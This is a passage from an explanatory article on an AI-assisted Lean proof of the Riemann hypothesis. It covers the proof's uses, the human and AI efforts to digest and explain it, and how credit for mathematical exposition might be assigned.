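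Appel and Haken could also say what each calculation was for, so they met Gibbons's minimum. Alpöge chose the general approach and guided Claude to the right setting, but he couldn't keep up near the end. The acceptance of the four-color theorem is good reason to expect mathematicians to accept his result, as most now seem to. It is little evidence of whether they will understand it, because Appel and Haken's strategy was clear from the beginning.

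### What can mathematicians do with the theorem now?

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis wherever they previously had to assume it, without knowing anything about Alpöge's proof. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for the number of primes up to x is wrong by less than √x × ln x / (8π), for every x from 2,657 upward. At one million, this guarantees an error below about 550, and the actual error is about 130. The guarantee is more useful when x is too large for anyone to count the primes up to it. At 10⁴⁰, about the first 17 digits of the estimate can be trusted.

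The generalized hypothesis also improves a test for prime numbers. Gary Miller's test, also from 1976, looks for evidence that a number n is composite by doing a calculation with each of a series of smaller numbers. Eric Bach later showed that the generalized hypothesis, if true, guarantees that n is prime when none of the numbers up to 2(ln n)² gives such evidence. For a 100-digit number, this means about 106,000 trials, which a computer can easily do. Since 2002, mathematicians have had another fast test that needs no unproved hypothesis, but its guaranteed running time grows faster as the numbers get longer.

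Anyone who wants to drop the assumption from an old paper must check which version the author used. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. Emil Artin conjectured what share of primes have the longest possible cycle, and the predicted share for ordinary decimals is about 37 percent. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 by assuming the hypothesis for a wider family of zeta functions than Alpöge's theorem covers, so that theorem alone doesn't remove his assumption.

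The ideas in the proof are much harder to use if nobody understands them. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A number theorist working on a different problem can't easily tell whether Alpöge's method would help or where it would fail.

But people with AI systems can already adapt the proof to a closely related problem before anyone understands it well. Axiom showed this by extending it to further zeta functions nine days after the announcement, although McBurnett points out that the extension still takes three published theorems as given. Adapting the proof to a distant problem will probably be harder, because someone has to recognize which parts of the proof matter. Even Alpöge doesn't know that yet. According to Landymore, he wrote on X that he bet most of the material was unnecessary.

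### How far has the explanation got?

He seems to have been right about the unnecessary material. On 25 November Luke Sernau, the GitHub user lsernau, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, which he wrote with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Rubinstein reports that it has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact edition of about 76,000. Someone who read one line every second, eight hours a day, would finish the readable edition in about ten and a half days, compared with 590 days for the original. But shorter code isn't always easier to understand, since the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

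People have also produced prose accounts. Rubinstein's longer guide works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. McBurnett says Rubinstein has since written a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which states which steps it takes on trust.

Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first establishes the one-sided limit on a weighted count of primes, and the other two deduce the hypothesis from it. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which uses chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another.

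Some invented algebra shows why a chain of that length might work. Each lift strengthens the limit by about the same amount, but the term needed to control the errors grows with the square of the number of lifts. Suppose that m lifts give m × E ≤ x + m², where E is the error in the count. Dividing by m gives E ≤ x/m + m. If x is one million, a single lift limits the error to 1,000,001, which is useless. A thousand lifts limit it to 2,000, but 100,000 lifts raise the limit to 100,010. The limit is lowest at m = √x, where it is 2√x, roughly the size that the Riemann hypothesis implies.

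The real inequality is far more complicated, but a person can remember this idea and try it on another problem. The idea doesn't explain why each lift strengthens the limit, and most of the theory is needed for that. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio has said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof didn't need a new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the atlas automatically, so it is weak evidence by itself. But if Nuccio and Zador are both right, specialists already understand many of the pieces and mainly have to learn how they fit together. They could divide the work, as Mazur divided Wiles's manuscript among six referees. Mathematicians might then collectively understand the proof years before any one of them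 understands all of it.

On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theater in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The turnout shows that mathematicians want an explanation. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

Some AI proofs take less time. By 19 October, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, human experts had worked through the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis*. One of the proofs was a 199-page paper in ordinary mathematical prose, which gave readers a place to start. The contrast suggests that a proof's form and length matter more than whether an AI wrote it.

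### Who should get credit for explaining a proof?

Tao's proposal to reward digestion would give mathematicians a reason to do this work. Digestion includes exposition, refereeing, publication and what he calls canonicalization, in which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this the most valuable part of the process. In the lecture McBurnett quotes, he also warns that journals and prizes date from a time when proofs were scarce and may not suit a time when they are abundant.

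Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT go further and want mathematicians to give up the "ownership culture", in which people compete to prove theorems and then have a lasting claim to fame. They think recognition should now come from exposition and teaching, which Thurston called "non-credit-producing". Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then.

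But AI can help with digestion too. Sernau, Rubinstein and Adriazola all used it. If committees start counting expositions, people can mass-produce them as easily as theorems, and mathematicians may race to publish the first readable account of a famous proof. Committees would do better to ask whether other people have learned from an exposition, for example whether someone has taught a course from it or used it to prove something new.

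Mathematicians also can't digest every result. Finding the right proof for each of the 377 in OpenAI's October release would take them years, and some may not deserve it. Braverman's argument that mathematicians can decide which questions are worth people's time helps here. A researcher who needs one routine inequality can rely on Lean and move on, while the Riemann hypothesis clearly justifies years of work.

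But people can't always tell from a theorem whether its proof is worth reading. Fermat's Last Theorem has few direct uses, but the methods Wiles developed to prove it changed number theory. If mathematicians had judged the proof only by the theorem's uses, they might have ignored it. So they should read at least some proofs of theorems that look unimportant, perhaps after asking an AI system to pick out unusual arguments.

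### Can AI explain its own proofs?

McBurnett reports that Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because models tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Claude's enormous written version of the Riemann proof had this problem. Alpöge found that its first theorem began by explaining that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

Models can do much better with familiar material. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, had Claude Fable 5.2 make an interactive introduction to the zeta function. It lets readers switch on one prime at a time and watch a product over the primes approach the sum that defines the function. People have explained the zeta function for generations, so a model has many good examples to learn from, but it has none for the new part of Alpöge's proof.

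An explanation can also be clear but unfaithful to the proof, meaning that it incorrectly describes the steps that make the proof work. Alpöge's account may not be entirely faithful. He warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing Claude's summary, which might make no sense.

Lean can help people check an explanation. Naskręcki's atlas links 107 definitions and results to exact places in the code, so readers can look up the formal statement of each one. Lean's kernel has also checked that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the limit from the first stage holds. Readers can therefore trust the connection between the first stage and the rest, even if they don't yet understand how to prove the limit.

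The kernel doesn't check whether the prose describes a lemma correctly or whether the explanation picks out the important lemmas. A specialist has to compare the prose with the formal proof, especially after the mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. To test a claim that an ingredient is essential, someone can also ask an AI system to prove the theorem without it. A successful proof would show that the claim was wrong, but a failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that it was right, because the system might have missed a proof that exists.

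A better test is to ask specialists who have studied the explanation to rebuild a step, or adapt it to a case it doesn't cover, without the code or help from a model. This is close to Buzzard's idea of understanding. If they could do this for the whole first stage, they would have their own proof, and it would hardly matter whether the explanation matched what Claude had originally done.
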